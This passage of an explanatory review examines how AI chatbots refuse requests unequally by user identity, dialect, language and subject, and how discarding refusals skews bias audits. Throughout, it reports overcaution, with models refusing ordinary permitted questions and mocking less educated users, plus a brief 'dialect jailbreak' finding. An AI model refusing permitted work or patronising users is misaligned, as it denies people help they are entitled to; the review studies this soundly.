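| Foreign, more educated | 3.77% | 0.02% | 0.60% |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9% | 0.03% | 1.83% |

The only figure that stands out is Claude 3 Opus's refusal rate for users with both a foreign background and little schooling, which was about three times its rate for users with no biography. Neither trait made much difference alone. The model declined to tell one such user when in the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, and another which radioactive process nuclear power plants use. It answered the same questions correctly for other users, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the refusals.

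When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 44% of Claude's replies to less educated users, compared with under 1% for highly educated users. One reply called the terminology in a question "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

Refusals also lower the accuracy figures, because Poole-Dayan and colleagues divided correct answers by all questions rather than by answered ones. In a related test, Claude scored 95.6% on the science questions with no biography and 69.3% when the biography described a less educated Iranian. Selective accuracy, which counts only answered questions, would have shown a smaller drop.

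The biographies are close to caricature. One describes Alexei, who comes from a small Russian village, goes fishing, mends old cars and writes in broken English. Few real users present themselves like this, and the researchers acknowledge that the biographies may exaggerate the effect. All three models have since been superseded, and two of them showed no such increase even in 2024. But a chatbot with a memory feature can carry personal details from one conversation to the next, so the model may now receive a biography without the user typing it.

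*Framing the Narrative* (2026) put user biographies before political questions and found that two Meta models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout, refused more often when the biography suggested conservative views. Llama 3.1 8B refused these users 34.6% of the time, 1.6 times its rate for users who seemed liberal. Its refusal rates varied even more by the user's stated race, with a spread of 17 percentage points.

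In *Refusal as Silence*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4V, an early OpenAI image model that is now long out of date, to say whether the person in a photo was female or male. GPT-4V refused significantly more often when the prompt described the user as transgender or non-binary. According to an earlier draft, *A Sociotechnical Lens for Evaluating Computer Vision Models* (2024), the team used 630 photos and 21 versions of the prompt, one with no description of the user and 20 that combined four gender identities with five racial groups.

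Google's reason for dropping its gender labels would also be a good reason to decline this task. But it applies equally to every user, so it can't justify refusing some users more than others.

The wording of the prompts allows another explanation. They asked the model to complete the user's own answer ("my response is"), with only "female" and "male" as options. GPT-4V may have refused because answering meant attributing a two-gender answer to a non-binary person, not because a non-binary person was asking for help. Either way, a non-binary researcher who wanted the photos sorted would have been refused.

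### Stated identity and dialect

People seldom tell a chatbot their race, but their writing may suggest it. Haq and Saldías (2026) compared these two signals in *Dialect vs Demographics*. They gave two small open models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B, the opening words of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences about race, gender, religion and politics, and asked them to complete each sentence.

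Some prompts began by describing the user as a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked in sales. Others left this out and gave the instruction in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), Singlish (Singaporean English) or standard American English. Qwen never refused. Gemma's refusals were nearly all "soft", meaning it cited no rule but still didn't complete the sentence, for example replying with a request for the full prompt.

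| Prompt | Soft refusals by Gemma, out of about 2,200 |
|---|---|
| Says the user is Black | 630 (29%) |
| Says the user is white or Singaporean | 424 on average (19%) |
| AAVE, no stated identity | 116 (5%) |
| Standard English, no stated identity | 95 (4%) |
| Singlish, no stated identity | 16 (1%) |

Changing only the word "white" to "Black" in the introduction raised the refusal rate by 7.5 points in a statistical model that allowed for differences between prompts. Changing "white" to "Singaporean" lowered the rate by 1.8 points.

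Haq and Saldías describe the low refusal rates for AAVE and Singlish as a "dialect jailbreak", in which writing in dialect bypasses the model's safety training. Their figures support this only for Singlish. Gemma refused slightly more often in AAVE than in standard English with no stated identity, so leaving out any mention of the user's race, rather than writing in dialect, removed the extra refusals.

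Most of these replies probably had nothing to do with safety. Only 38 of the 1,743 refusals were outright. The prompts were sentence fragments, so a model that asked for the full prompt may have been confused. But that doesn't explain why it was confused more often when the user was Black, and the user still has to ask again. An audit that counted only outright refusals would have missed the problem, because prompts that stated a white identity received the most of those, with 15.

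The researchers wrote the dialect prompts with help from a language model rather than from native speakers. Only the instruction was in dialect, so someone who writes a whole conversation in AAVE might get different results.

### The language of the question

Refusals can vary by language, as abstentions did in Yao and colleagues' voice-assistant test, but with less of a pattern.

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) asked nine leading models how they would vote in 48 Swiss referendums. The questions used the government's official texts in German, French, Italian and Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. Each question came with a brief summary, a longer description, or the full text with arguments from both sides.

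- Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the brief questions in German but 54% in Romansh. With the full text, its refusal rate fell to 13%.
- Grok 4.20, from xAI, refused more when it had more information. With the two longer versions it refused 50–73% of the questions in French and 22–27% in German, compared with less than 9% in all other cases.
- Mistral Large refused 42% of the brief questions in Romansh.

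Romansh speakers therefore got more answers than German speakers from Gemini but lost many answers from Mistral. A company could reasonably decide that its chatbot shouldn't tell people how to vote, but that policy would apply in every language, no matter how long a text the user pasted in.

Barmettler counted ambiguous or multi-paragraph replies as refusals because the models were told to answer only yes or no. Some of Mistral's refusals in Romansh may therefore be failures to follow the format in a language it handles badly. This still serves users poorly, but the remedy would be better training in Romansh rather than a looser safety policy. Each rate is also based on at most 48 questions. The models were the companies' flagships in early 2026, and newer ones have since replaced them.

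### Abusive requests about a group

The largest test of how refusals vary by subject used only requests that a model ought to refuse. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) wrote 800 templates for abusive text, such as a story in which an employer turns someone away because of their background. They filled each template with each of 41 groups and sent the resulting 32,800 requests to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, three models from 2024 that have since been superseded.

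| | Refused most often | Refused least often |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Mexicans | Americans, Canadians, French people |
| Gender | Transgender men and women | Men, women |
| Religion | Jews, Muslims | Taoists |
| Sexual orientation | Varied by model | Heterosexual people |

These are overall patterns, and there were exceptions. GPT-4o's responses, for example, showed no statistically clear difference by gender.

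Here the groups at the top of the table are the better protected ones. If a model refuses to list stereotypes about Mexicans but lists them for French people, it produces insults only about French people. Khorramrouz and Levy also counted partial refusals, in which the model adds a disclaimer but complies. One model warned that it didn't mean to perpetuate stereotypes, then argued that Canadians make poor leaders in technology companies. Anyone posting the essay could delete the warning.

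One could defend the gap on the grounds that propaganda about Jews or transgender people adds to hostility that already gets people attacked, while a rude essay about Canadians probably does little harm. A developer with limited time might sensibly deal with the worst cases first.

But the pattern doesn't follow the risk of harm very closely. Women are frequent targets of abuse and were among the least refused groups, and Taoists are a small minority in most countries. Adding "men" to a highly refused nationality or religion typically produced a refusal rate between those for the two groups, so an abusive request about men from that group was more likely to succeed than one about the group as a whole.

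Closing this gap shouldn't require levelling down, because every request in the test is abusive and a model could refuse them all without any legitimate user losing anything. But models are sometimes also cautious with requests that aren't abusive.

### Harmless requests about people

*VISTA* (2026) measured how often six models refused to answer questions about photos of people. Four refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group, but the other two refused often.

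| Person in the photo | Qwen2-VL | Phi-3.5-Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 50.8% | 64.7% |
| Hispanic | 41.4% | 60.5% |
| Middle Eastern | 37.5% | 49.1% |
| White | 36.6% | 58.3% |
| Black | 35.4% | 54.4% |

Both 2024 models refused most often when the photo showed an Asian person. They also refused slightly more often for white people than for Black people, which doesn't fit the idea that models refuse most often for marginalised groups.

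Most of Qwen2-VL's refusals included a statement that people shouldn't be judged on their appearance. That is a good reply to someone asking whether a stranger looks honest, but it fails a blind user who wants to know what is in a picture. Such a user would get these refusals more often with photos of Asian relatives or colleagues.

*Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT refused photo edits involving a gay identity at a different rate from edits involving a straight one. GPT also sometimes refused a request on one attempt and accepted it on the next, while Google's Gemini refused less often and more consistently. Researchers who send each request only once may therefore mistake chance variation for a difference between groups.

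Refusals can also vary with the identity of a character the model is asked to play, rather than that of the asker or the subject. In *From Anger to Joy*, Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025) told four models to adopt a nationality and name the emotion they would feel in various situations. Llama 3.2 3B refused 6.0% of the time when the nationality was from the Asia-Pacific region and 3.3% to 3.8% of the time for other regions. For example, when told to be North Korean, it refused to say how it would feel about getting into a crowded bus. GPT-4o-mini never refused, and the other two models almost never did.

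A model's refusal to write about ordinary life in North Korea affects anyone who wants to write about the subject, rather than a particular group of users. It also affects North Koreans themselves, because the model treats them as a sensitive topic even in requests about everyday activities such as catching a bus.

### Criticism of governments

The tests so far mostly used requests about groups with some claim to protection. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) looked at subjects with much less claim to it. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, and Meta funds it through a trust.

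In March 2026 the Board asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) have no such laws or don't enforce them. The Board repeated each request five times, always in English and from Australia.

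On average, the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% of requests about the restrictive ones. The models differed widely, as these eight show.

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
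| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand or the Saudi crown prince. Some of its refusals cited a rule against targeting any political leader, though its flyers against Trump broke that rule. The Board warns that a model's explanation for a refusal isn't reliable evidence of the cause.

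The best argument for these refusals is that they protect the user, but a warning alongside the flyer would give the same protection and leave the decision to the person taking the risk. The flyer prompt mentions a protest in Thailand, where insulting the king is a crime, and gives no indication that the user is in Australia, so a careful friend might also hesitate to write it.

Local law can't be the whole explanation either. Taiwan strongly protects speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other permissive places. The Board couldn't determine the causes but suggests that both the training text and the companies' later adjustments may contribute.

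The gap also appeared only for requests for flyers and limericks. When the Board asked for opinions about governments, the models refused 41% of the time for both sets of places. They refused more than 90% of requests to justify or satirise violence, again with no clear difference between the sets. The gap for flyers and limericks is statistically clear, but its size is uncertain, as expected with a sample of ten places. The Board estimates that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places, with a plausible range from 2.8 to 27.

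A model that refuses to criticise some governments more often than others can also end up refusing some groups of users more often, because people mostly want to criticise the government they know. A Saudi exile in Brisbane who asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a flyer criticising the Saudi government would have been refused far more often than a British expatriate who asked for one criticising the British government, even though neither had mentioned their background. Newer models have since replaced most of those the Board tested, and some, such as Claude Opus 4.1, were already out of date at the time.

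### Filters for text and images

Similarly, a content filter may wrongly delete posts by members of a group, or other people's posts about that group.

Haq and Saldías describe *Differential Tweetment* (Ball-Burack et al., 2021), which found that systems for detecting harmful tweets disproportionately flagged posts that resembled African American English. A 2022 study by Harris and colleagues traced part of the problem to filters reacting to grammar and word choice, regardless of what the writer meant.

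Training can also put a dialect at a disadvantage twice before anyone uses the chatbot, first when developers filter the training text and again when they score the model's replies. Nobody is notified when text is filtered out. According to Haq and Saldías, Deas and colleagues found in 2025 that automated filters for quality and toxicity disproportionately removed African American Language, which made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training collections. Also in 2025, Mire and colleagues tested reward models, which score a chatbot's possible replies during training. These models were about 4% less accurate on text in African American Language and often scored the standard English version higher.

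The toxicity detector that Surana tested in 2026 made many errors on comments that mention white people, which shows that failures on posts about a group don't affect only minorities. However, it was a small research model, and commercial moderation systems may behave differently.

Image filters differ even in the direction of their gender bias. In *Architecture Matters*, Zawadzka and Głomb (2026) measured how often moderation systems wrongly flagged harmless web images as sexual or otherwise unsuitable. They compared older classifiers with newer vision-language models that give reasons for their decisions. Both strictness and the gender gap varied greatly, and two of the models were noticeably stricter on images of men. A platform that changed suppliers could therefore reverse the bias without meaning to.

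### Filters around a chatbot

An apparent refusal by a chatbot may come from a separate filter. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three ways a request can fail: a classifier blocks it before it reaches the model, the model writes a refusal, or a second filter rejects the model's reply.

The paper tested newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, than most of the studies that compare refusals by group. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that are easy to mistake for harmful ones, the input classifier blocked 17.4% of prompts and Opus 5 itself refused another 6.2%. The classifier accounted for nearly three-quarters of the apparent over-caution. On XSTest, an older set of the same kind, the models now write refusals for less than 3% of prompts, but on the newer FalseReject set they still do so for 15% to 45%.

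These figures aren't broken down by group, but they affect how to read the ones that are. The Oversight Board switched off its cloud providers' optional safety filters, so its results mainly reflect the models' own refusals. An app with those filters on might refuse people more often, and the gap between countries might be wider or narrower.

Counting refusals by keyword is another source of error. A keyword count showed GPT-5 mini refusing 32.8% of prompts, nearly five times Opus 5's 7.0%. When judges assessed the full replies, the figures were 20.9% and 11.5%, a less than twofold difference. GPT-5 mini often opens with an apology and then answers, while Opus 5 tends to refuse conversationally, without the usual phrases.

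The same error could create or hide a gap between groups if a model words its refusals differently for different people, as Claude 3 Opus did when it answered less educated users in mock dialect. Haq and Saldías checked 504 replies by hand to guard against this and found that their keywords had caught nearly all the refusals. A test of a chatbot with filters would also need to record which layer stopped each request, because a developer can adjust a biased classifier without retraining the model.

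## Do refusals remove bias or hide it from audits?

Refusals can both remove bias and hide it from audits. If a chatbot refuses to write an insulting story about a group, nobody reads the insult. But auditors usually measure bias by scoring what a model writes, and many discard refusals first. The score then doesn't show whether the model refuses some groups more often than others, or what it would have written if it hadn't refused.

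### The prompts missing from a bias score

In a hypothetical test, a tester sends a model 100 prompts about each of two groups, A and B. The model answers them all, and 30 of its replies about group A are biased, compared with 10 about group B. The developer then trains the model to refuse risky prompts. It now refuses 60 prompts about group A, including 25 of the 30 that had received biased replies, and none about group B.

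| | Group A | Group B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased replies before the training | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| Refusals after the training | 60 | 0 | |
| Biased replies after the training | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Bias score, refusals discarded | 12.5% | 10% | 1.25 |
| Bias score, refusals counted as unbiased | 5% | 10% | 0.5 |
| Unbiased answers after the training | 35 | 90 | |

The model now treats group A much better by either score. Part of the improvement is real, because the model writes 5 biased replies about group A instead of 30. But it also refuses half of the 70 prompts about group A that it used to answer without bias, and neither score includes that loss.

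If refusals are discarded, the score can also move without any change in the number of biased replies. Let *b* be the share of replies that would be biased if the model answered everything. Let *r*₁ be the share of those prompts that it refuses, and *r*₂ the share of the other prompts that it refuses. The score is then:

*b*(1 − *r*₁) / (*b*(1 − *r*₁) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *r*₂))

This has the same form as selective accuracy, with refusals in place of abstentions. The score falls only if *r*₁ is greater than *r*₂. If the model refused 60 of the harmless prompts about group A and none of the others, its score would rise from 30% to 75%, although it would still write the same 30 biased replies.

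An auditor who sees only the final replies can't calculate *r*₁ or *r*₂. For group A, the auditor knows that 5 prompts got a biased reply and 60 got a refusal. Without refusals, the number of biased replies could have been anything from 5 to 65.

### Seven scoring methods and 154 refusals

*Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) tests whether common scoring methods can detect unequal refusals. The prompts described Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. One set asked how the model would feel about situations such as renting a room to the person or working with them. The other asked what to do about practical matters such as housing assistance. Three small open models produced 360 responses to each set.

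Gemma 3 and Mistral never refused. All 154 confirmed refusals came from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Llama's refusals | North Korean | American | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about feelings | 43 of 60 | 20 of 60 | 2.15 |
| Questions about actions | 58 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 1.76 |

The researchers first discarded the refusals, as many audits do, and scored the other responses with seven methods: two lists of biased or hateful words, one classifier trained on toxic comments, and four language models acting as judges. They then put the refusals back and scored everything again. For each method, the table gives the ratio of the North Korean score to the American one, so a figure above 1 means that responses about North Koreans scored as more biased.

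| Method | Feelings, refusals discarded | Feelings, refusals included | Actions, refusals discarded | Actions, refusals included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon (word list) | 2.16 | 1.95 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| HurtLex (word list) | 0.79 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 1.50 |
| Llama as judge | 2.38 | 2.03 | 6.19 | 4.88 |
| Mistral as judge | 4.96 | 3.78 | No responses flagged | No responses flagged |

When refusals were included, every method in the table except HurtLex showed less bias against North Koreans, the more-refused group. Most methods scored a polite refusal as unbiased because it contains no insult, and more of the responses about North Koreans were refusals. The two judges still found more bias in responses about North Koreans, but less than before. On questions about actions, however, Bias-Lexicon went from near parity to favouring North Koreans, because Llama had refused to answer about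 them 58 times out of 60.

HurtLex seemed to do better only because every refusal counted as hateful language. The software split "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is an entry in the HurtLex list. After the researchers deleted that entry, the ratios with refusals included were 0.77 and 0.97.

The other three methods couldn't help either. The toxicity classifier flagged no refusals, and two versions of Gemma flagged most responses of every kind.

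Finding out which group a model refuses more often requires comparing refusal rates across groups, so a better judge of single responses wouldn't solve the problem. The Llama judge flagged 17 refusals, and 10 of its explanations described refusing as a form of unequal service. But it applied the same reasoning to refusals about Americans, because it judged each response separately, without data on which group the model refused more often.

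Refusals are easy to miscount. An early version of the researchers' filter searched for "can't" with a straight apostrophe and missed 20 refusals about North Koreans that used a curly one. Without those 20, the ratio for questions about actions would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76.

The study can't show how common the problem is, since only one of its three models refused anything and all three are far smaller than leading commercial models. Llama may also have refused because of international sanctions on North Korea rather than the person's nationality itself. These limits affect the explanation for Llama's refusals more than the finding about scoring, which requires only a set of responses with unequal refusals.

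### The two-channel audit

Kashif and colleagues recommend that audits report each group's refusal rate and the amount of bias among the answers the model does give. In the invented example, the audit would report a 60% refusal rate and 12.5% biased answers for group A, and a 0% refusal rate and 10% biased answers for group B. A reader could then see both the unequal service and the remaining bias, and work out that 5 in every 100 prompts about group A got a biased reply.

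They also suggest a separate category for replies that open with a disclaimer, such as a reminder that the model is an AI, and then answer the question. In their data on feelings, there were 28 such replies for Americans and 8 for North Koreans, out of 180 prompts per nationality across the three models. Counting only true refusals, the rates were 11% for Americans and 24% for North Koreans. Counting the disclaimers as refusals too would have raised the rates to 27% and 28%, almost erasing the gap.

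Researchers have tried two ways to find out what a model would have written if it had not refused. In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) suppressed a model's refusals and found that preferences between groups appeared. Other researchers have looked for questions that reveal the same preferences without triggering a refusal.

### Seven tasks

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, tested seven recent models on about 45,000 prompts. The prompts covered nine kinds of bias, including caste, race, gender and nationality, and seven tasks. Some tasks were explicit, such as choosing which of two people should dine with the village elders, and others were implicit, such as filling in a blank. The stereotype score is the share of answered prompts on which the model made the stereotypical choice, and the researchers treat 0.5 as neutral.

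| Task | Type | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Range across seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two people | Explicit | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Say which of two sentences is more plausible | Explicit | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.16–0.82 |
| Write a longer passage | Partly explicit | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.32–0.98 |
| Complete a sentence | Implicit | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.57–0.99 |
| Fill in a blank | Implicit | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99–1.00 |
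| Choose how a story continues | Implicit | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15–0.38 |
| Assign two people to two roles | Implicit | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.07–0.98 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that models counter stereotypes on explicit tasks but reproduce them on implicit ones, because they learned in safety training to recognise obvious tests. The refusal rates modestly support this. On average, the models refused 16.1% of the choices between two people and 9.7% of the sentence completions.

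The scores mostly don't fit the idea that implicit tasks reveal bias that explicit tasks hide. When GPT-5.4-mini did choose between two people, it made the stereotypical choice every time, but it completed only 57% of sentences stereotypically. Four of the seven models had a higher average score on the explicit tasks than on the implicit ones, and the lowest score in the study, 0.07, came from an implicit task. The results do show that a model's score depends heavily on the task, so an audit that uses only one task could reach a very different verdict from an audit that uses another.

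Some of the confusion comes from the denominator used for the scores. GPT-5.4-mini refused 22.9% of the 2,478 choices between two people, but only 1,227 count as answered, so about 28% were left out for some reason other than refusal. The next table recalculates the scores over all prompts.

| | Choose between two people | Complete a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, stereotypical share of answers | 100% | 57% |
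| GPT-5.4-mini, stereotypical share of all prompts | 50% | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, stereotypical share of answers | 91% | 87% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, stereotypical share of all prompts | 38% | 62% |

Across all prompts, both models produced stereotypes more often on the implicit task, as Kumar and colleagues' theory predicts. Across only the prompts they answered, both did so more often on the explicit task. Both rates are valid. The rate across all prompts is closer to what users would see, while the rate across answered prompts is closer to what the model does when it chooses an answer.

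There are other reasons for caution:

- GPT-5.4-mini was also the judge for three tasks: the longer passages, the sentence completions and the role assignments. It had the lowest score of all seven models on each of these, and on none of the four tasks that the researchers scored by fixed rules. The judge agreed well with human reviewers overall, but it may have been lenient towards its own answers.
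- A score of 0.5 isn't always neutral. The story task offered three options, so a model choosing at random would score 0.33, and most of the models scored below that.
- Some prompts asked for stereotypes. The role task told models to rely on "common societal perceptions". Similarly, a model that fills in "Brahmin" as the person considered "pure and sacred" may be describing the caste system accurately rather than endorsing it.

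All six researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI safety products and so has a commercial interest in showing that standard tests miss problems. That is a reason to check the headline against the tables, though not to dismiss the data.

One finding holds up better. On the fill-in-the-blank task, models refused negative descriptions more often than positive ones.

| Kind of bias | Refusals, negative descriptions | Refusals, positive descriptions |
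|---|---|---|
| Race | 13.6% | 3.4% |
| Political affiliation | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Caste | 8.7% | 1.0% |
| Gender | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| Social class | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Calling one caste "polluted" expresses the same ranking as calling another "pure", so an audit that tested only for insults would miss half of it. Blocking insults first still makes sense because they do more obvious harm, but the refusals did little to stop them. Even for race, the models refused fewer than one in seven of the negative prompts, and when they answered, they nearly always chose the stereotypical group.

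### Associations that models don't refuse

GPT-4 did well on the standard bias tests of its time. When a question gave too little information to say which of two people was at fault, it correctly said so 98% of the time. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, then gave GPT-4 and seven other models a task adapted from psychology. The model gets a list of words and must write one of two names or group labels next to each. For the names Julia and Ben, with words about weddings and offices, the score is:

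share of Julia's words that are about weddings + share of Ben's words that are about offices − 1

The score is 0 if both names get the same mix of words and 1 if the split is completely stereotypical. In one trial, GPT-4 wrote "white" next to all eight pleasant words and "black" next to all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1. Of the 21 stereotypes tested, 19 appeared across the eight models. The models never refused this task, but they refused about 20% of a related set of decisions, such as which of two people should apply for which job.

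These models are now old, but some later ones show the same pattern. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* used the same kind of test on medical topics and found an average score of 0.38, with the strongest associations for race (0.61).

Images can produce a similar contrast. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) showed four open models more than 800 pictures of workers whose gender wasn't visible. When asked what the person was doing, three models almost never mentioned gender, so an audit of these descriptions would find little or no bias. The researchers then asked the models to guess "male" or "female".

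| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | "Male" guesses, range across four models |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33–58% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88–97% |
| Babysitter | 93% | 72–97% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12–40% |

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of each picture with lists of male and female words. For hairdressers, florists and preschool teachers, the representations in the middle layers were closer to the female words, but this association faded or reversed in the last layers, and the models usually answered "male". One model showed a milder form of the same pattern before it was trained to follow instructions, so safety training probably didn't create the pattern.

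In this case, the neutral description is also the right one. Nobody can see the florist's gender, so "a person arranging flowers" withholds nothing from the user. A forced guess can also exaggerate a weak tendency, because a model that gives "male" a probability of 55% for every picture may answer "male" every time. The researchers acknowledge that people don't use these models by forcing guesses. They worry that companies reuse a model's internal representations for image search, ranking and automated screening, where the association can affect results without the model ever writing a neutral description, but they didn't test such a system.

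### "Harm laundering" in GPT models

*Harm Laundering in GPT Models* (Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed, 2026) is the largest study of the harms that remain after safety training. It covers 450,000 completions of openings such as "Women can" and "Why are men so", collected from 15 OpenAI models ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-5. The paper defines "harm laundering" as a safety measure that seems to reduce a harm but turns it into a form that the usual tests can't detect.

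Groups of completions about rape were common in the early models, especially for openings about women, but had disappeared by GPT-4. Wyer and colleagues argue that subtler differences replaced them. Their main example is that GPT-5 mentioned breast cancer in 701 of 10,000 completions about men and in none about women. Three automatic classifiers found nothing wrong with the completions about men.

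There may be a more innocent explanation. People often say "men can get breast cancer" because the fact is surprising, but few would bother to say that women can. Many of GPT-5's replies also weren't really completions. It answered one "Men can" prompt by listing questions the user might have meant, including whether men can get breast cancer. When the researchers told GPT-5 that its job was to complete sentences, several differences between men and women shrank sharply.

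The study's check with human readers also weakens the case for hidden sexism in the newer models. The readers looked at completions that a sexism detector had flagged but a toxicity classifier had passed. They agreed that the text was demeaning or stereotyping in 77% of cases for GPT-2, 69% for GPT-3, none for GPT-4 and 8% for GPT-5. The sample had only 62 completions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the decline is large.

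Without the extra instruction, GPT-5 refused 11.52% of the prompts about women and 0.59% of those about men, and the researchers left the refusals out of their main scores. They argue that the true level of harm towards women is therefore higher than measured. They could be right, because the sexism detector flagged only about 0.4% of the completions about women that the toxicity classifier had passed. If one in ten of the refused prompts would have led to a similar completion, that rate would nearly quadruple, to about 1.5%.

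GPT-5 never wrote the completions it refused, so no user read them. Wyer and colleagues note that GPT-5 often cited sexism when it refused, and they treat this as direct evidence of the completions it predicted. But a model's stated reason for refusing is weak evidence of the cause, as the Oversight Board warned about refusals to criticise governments. What the gap means also depends on which prompts GPT-5 refused. Refusing to finish "Why are women so" may protect women from a stereotype, while refusing to finish "Women can" makes the model less useful for writing about them.

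### When an association stays unexpressed

The main objection to searching for hidden bias is that an association may harm nobody if the model never acts on it. People also know many stereotypes that they don't act on. Bai and colleagues accept part of this point. They don't necessarily want a model with no such associations, because it might be unable to recognise a stereotype.

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) provide some support for the objection in *Bias in Language Models*. They ran three standard tests of gender bias on seven models, then had the same models write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users, and exercises for people learning English. Among three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, the medium one was the least biased on all three standard tests. On the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the average of three expected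 from picking a model at random. The models are old, and the study covered only gender and occupations. The finding also casts doubt on reassuring results, because a model that passes a standard test may still write biased stories.

Bai and colleagues found that each one-point rise in GPT-4's association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. But GPT-4 made the word associations and the decision in a single prompt, so its word choices may have influenced the decision. The researchers also designed the decisions to match the word lists, which they acknowledge may make the decisions less realistic. GPT-4 was less biased when it judged one person at a time. For example, it usually agreed that a woman should study science, but when it had to assign a man and a woman to different subjects, it tended to give science to the man.

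Hiring is a more realistic test. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models, each on 24,024 pairs of job applications with names that suggested different races. The bias reversed direction between older and newer models. Only one model favoured white-sounding names, and the models that favoured Black-sounding names also tended to favour women's names. Earlier studies reviewed in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) mostly found a preference for women too, though the direction may depend on how the task is worded.

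A tester who knew only that models tend to link "black" with unpleasant words would have predicted the opposite result for race. Hidden associations therefore don't reliably predict who will lose out in a real decision. But the models still treated applicants differently because of their names, so the hiring results don't show that the models are fair.

Researchers would need to measure associations and realistic decisions in the same models, in separate conversations, to answer the objection. They could give each model thousands of pairs of job applications or patient notes that differ only in the person's group, and record both refusals and decisions. If models with stronger associations also had larger gaps between groups, the associations would be a useful warning. Stronger evidence would come from weakening an association inside a model and checking whether its decisions changed. For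 image models, researchers could build a search engine from the internal representations and check whether a search for "florist" or "engineer" returned too few women.

If the associations had no effect on any of these tasks, a developer could reasonably leave them alone. Unequal refusals would still need attention because users experience them directly.

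## How can one tell a repair from a concealed defect?

A repair changes whatever made a model's outputs wrong, while suppression only stops people from receiving some of those outputs and may leave the fault in place. Suppression can still be the right decision, and six questions help distinguish defensible suppression from suppression that hides a defect. Three come from the literature, and the other three are a synthesis of the cases above.

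| Question | Origin |
|---|---|
| Would the error return if the developer lifted the suppression? | Synthesis, using methods from research on unlearning and refusals |
| Does each group end up better off once the fallback counts too? | Literature: Madras and colleagues score the model and the human together |
| Does the developer report abstentions by group? | Literature: Jones and colleagues for abstentions, Kashif and colleagues for refusals |
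| Should a model do this task at all? | Literature: Yang and colleagues on labels that a photo can't support |
| Is the silence wider or narrower than the fault? | Synthesis, close to the legal requirement that a measure be reasonably necessary |
| Is there a dated plan to repair the model? | Synthesis |

### Lifting the suppression

Suppose a developer announces that an update has raised accuracy for group B from 70% to 90%. The developer may have trained a better model or only raised the confidence threshold. An auditor can find out by making the new model answer every group B case. If it gets 88% of them right, the model has improved. If it still gets 70% right, the update only changed which answers people see.

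The same approach works for other suppressions. A company that has blocked a label can run the model without the block on a private set of photos and count how many people would get the label. Researchers can switch off a chatbot's refusals, as Himelstein and colleagues did, and read what it writes. Outsiders seldom have the access to do either. The chatbot's answers are also harder to interpret than the label counts, because a model that has to answer may write something it would never write in ordinary use.

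If the error returns, the developer hasn't repaired the model, but that alone doesn't make the suppression wrong. For example, a model that passes blurred scans to a radiologist would misread many of them if it had to answer, and the hospital knows this. Whether the missing repair matters depends on what happens to the people who get no output and whether anyone can see how many there are.

### Better off, or only more equal

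In the earlier example with normally distributed margins, the model was right about 93% of group A and 40% of group B. Suppose a clinic switched it off and sent everyone to a reviewer who is right 85% of the time. Accuracy would fall by 8 percentage points for group A and rise by 45 for group B. Overall accuracy would fall from 88% to 85% because group A makes up 90% of the population. The clinic could reasonably prefer either arrangement, since each is better for one of the groups.

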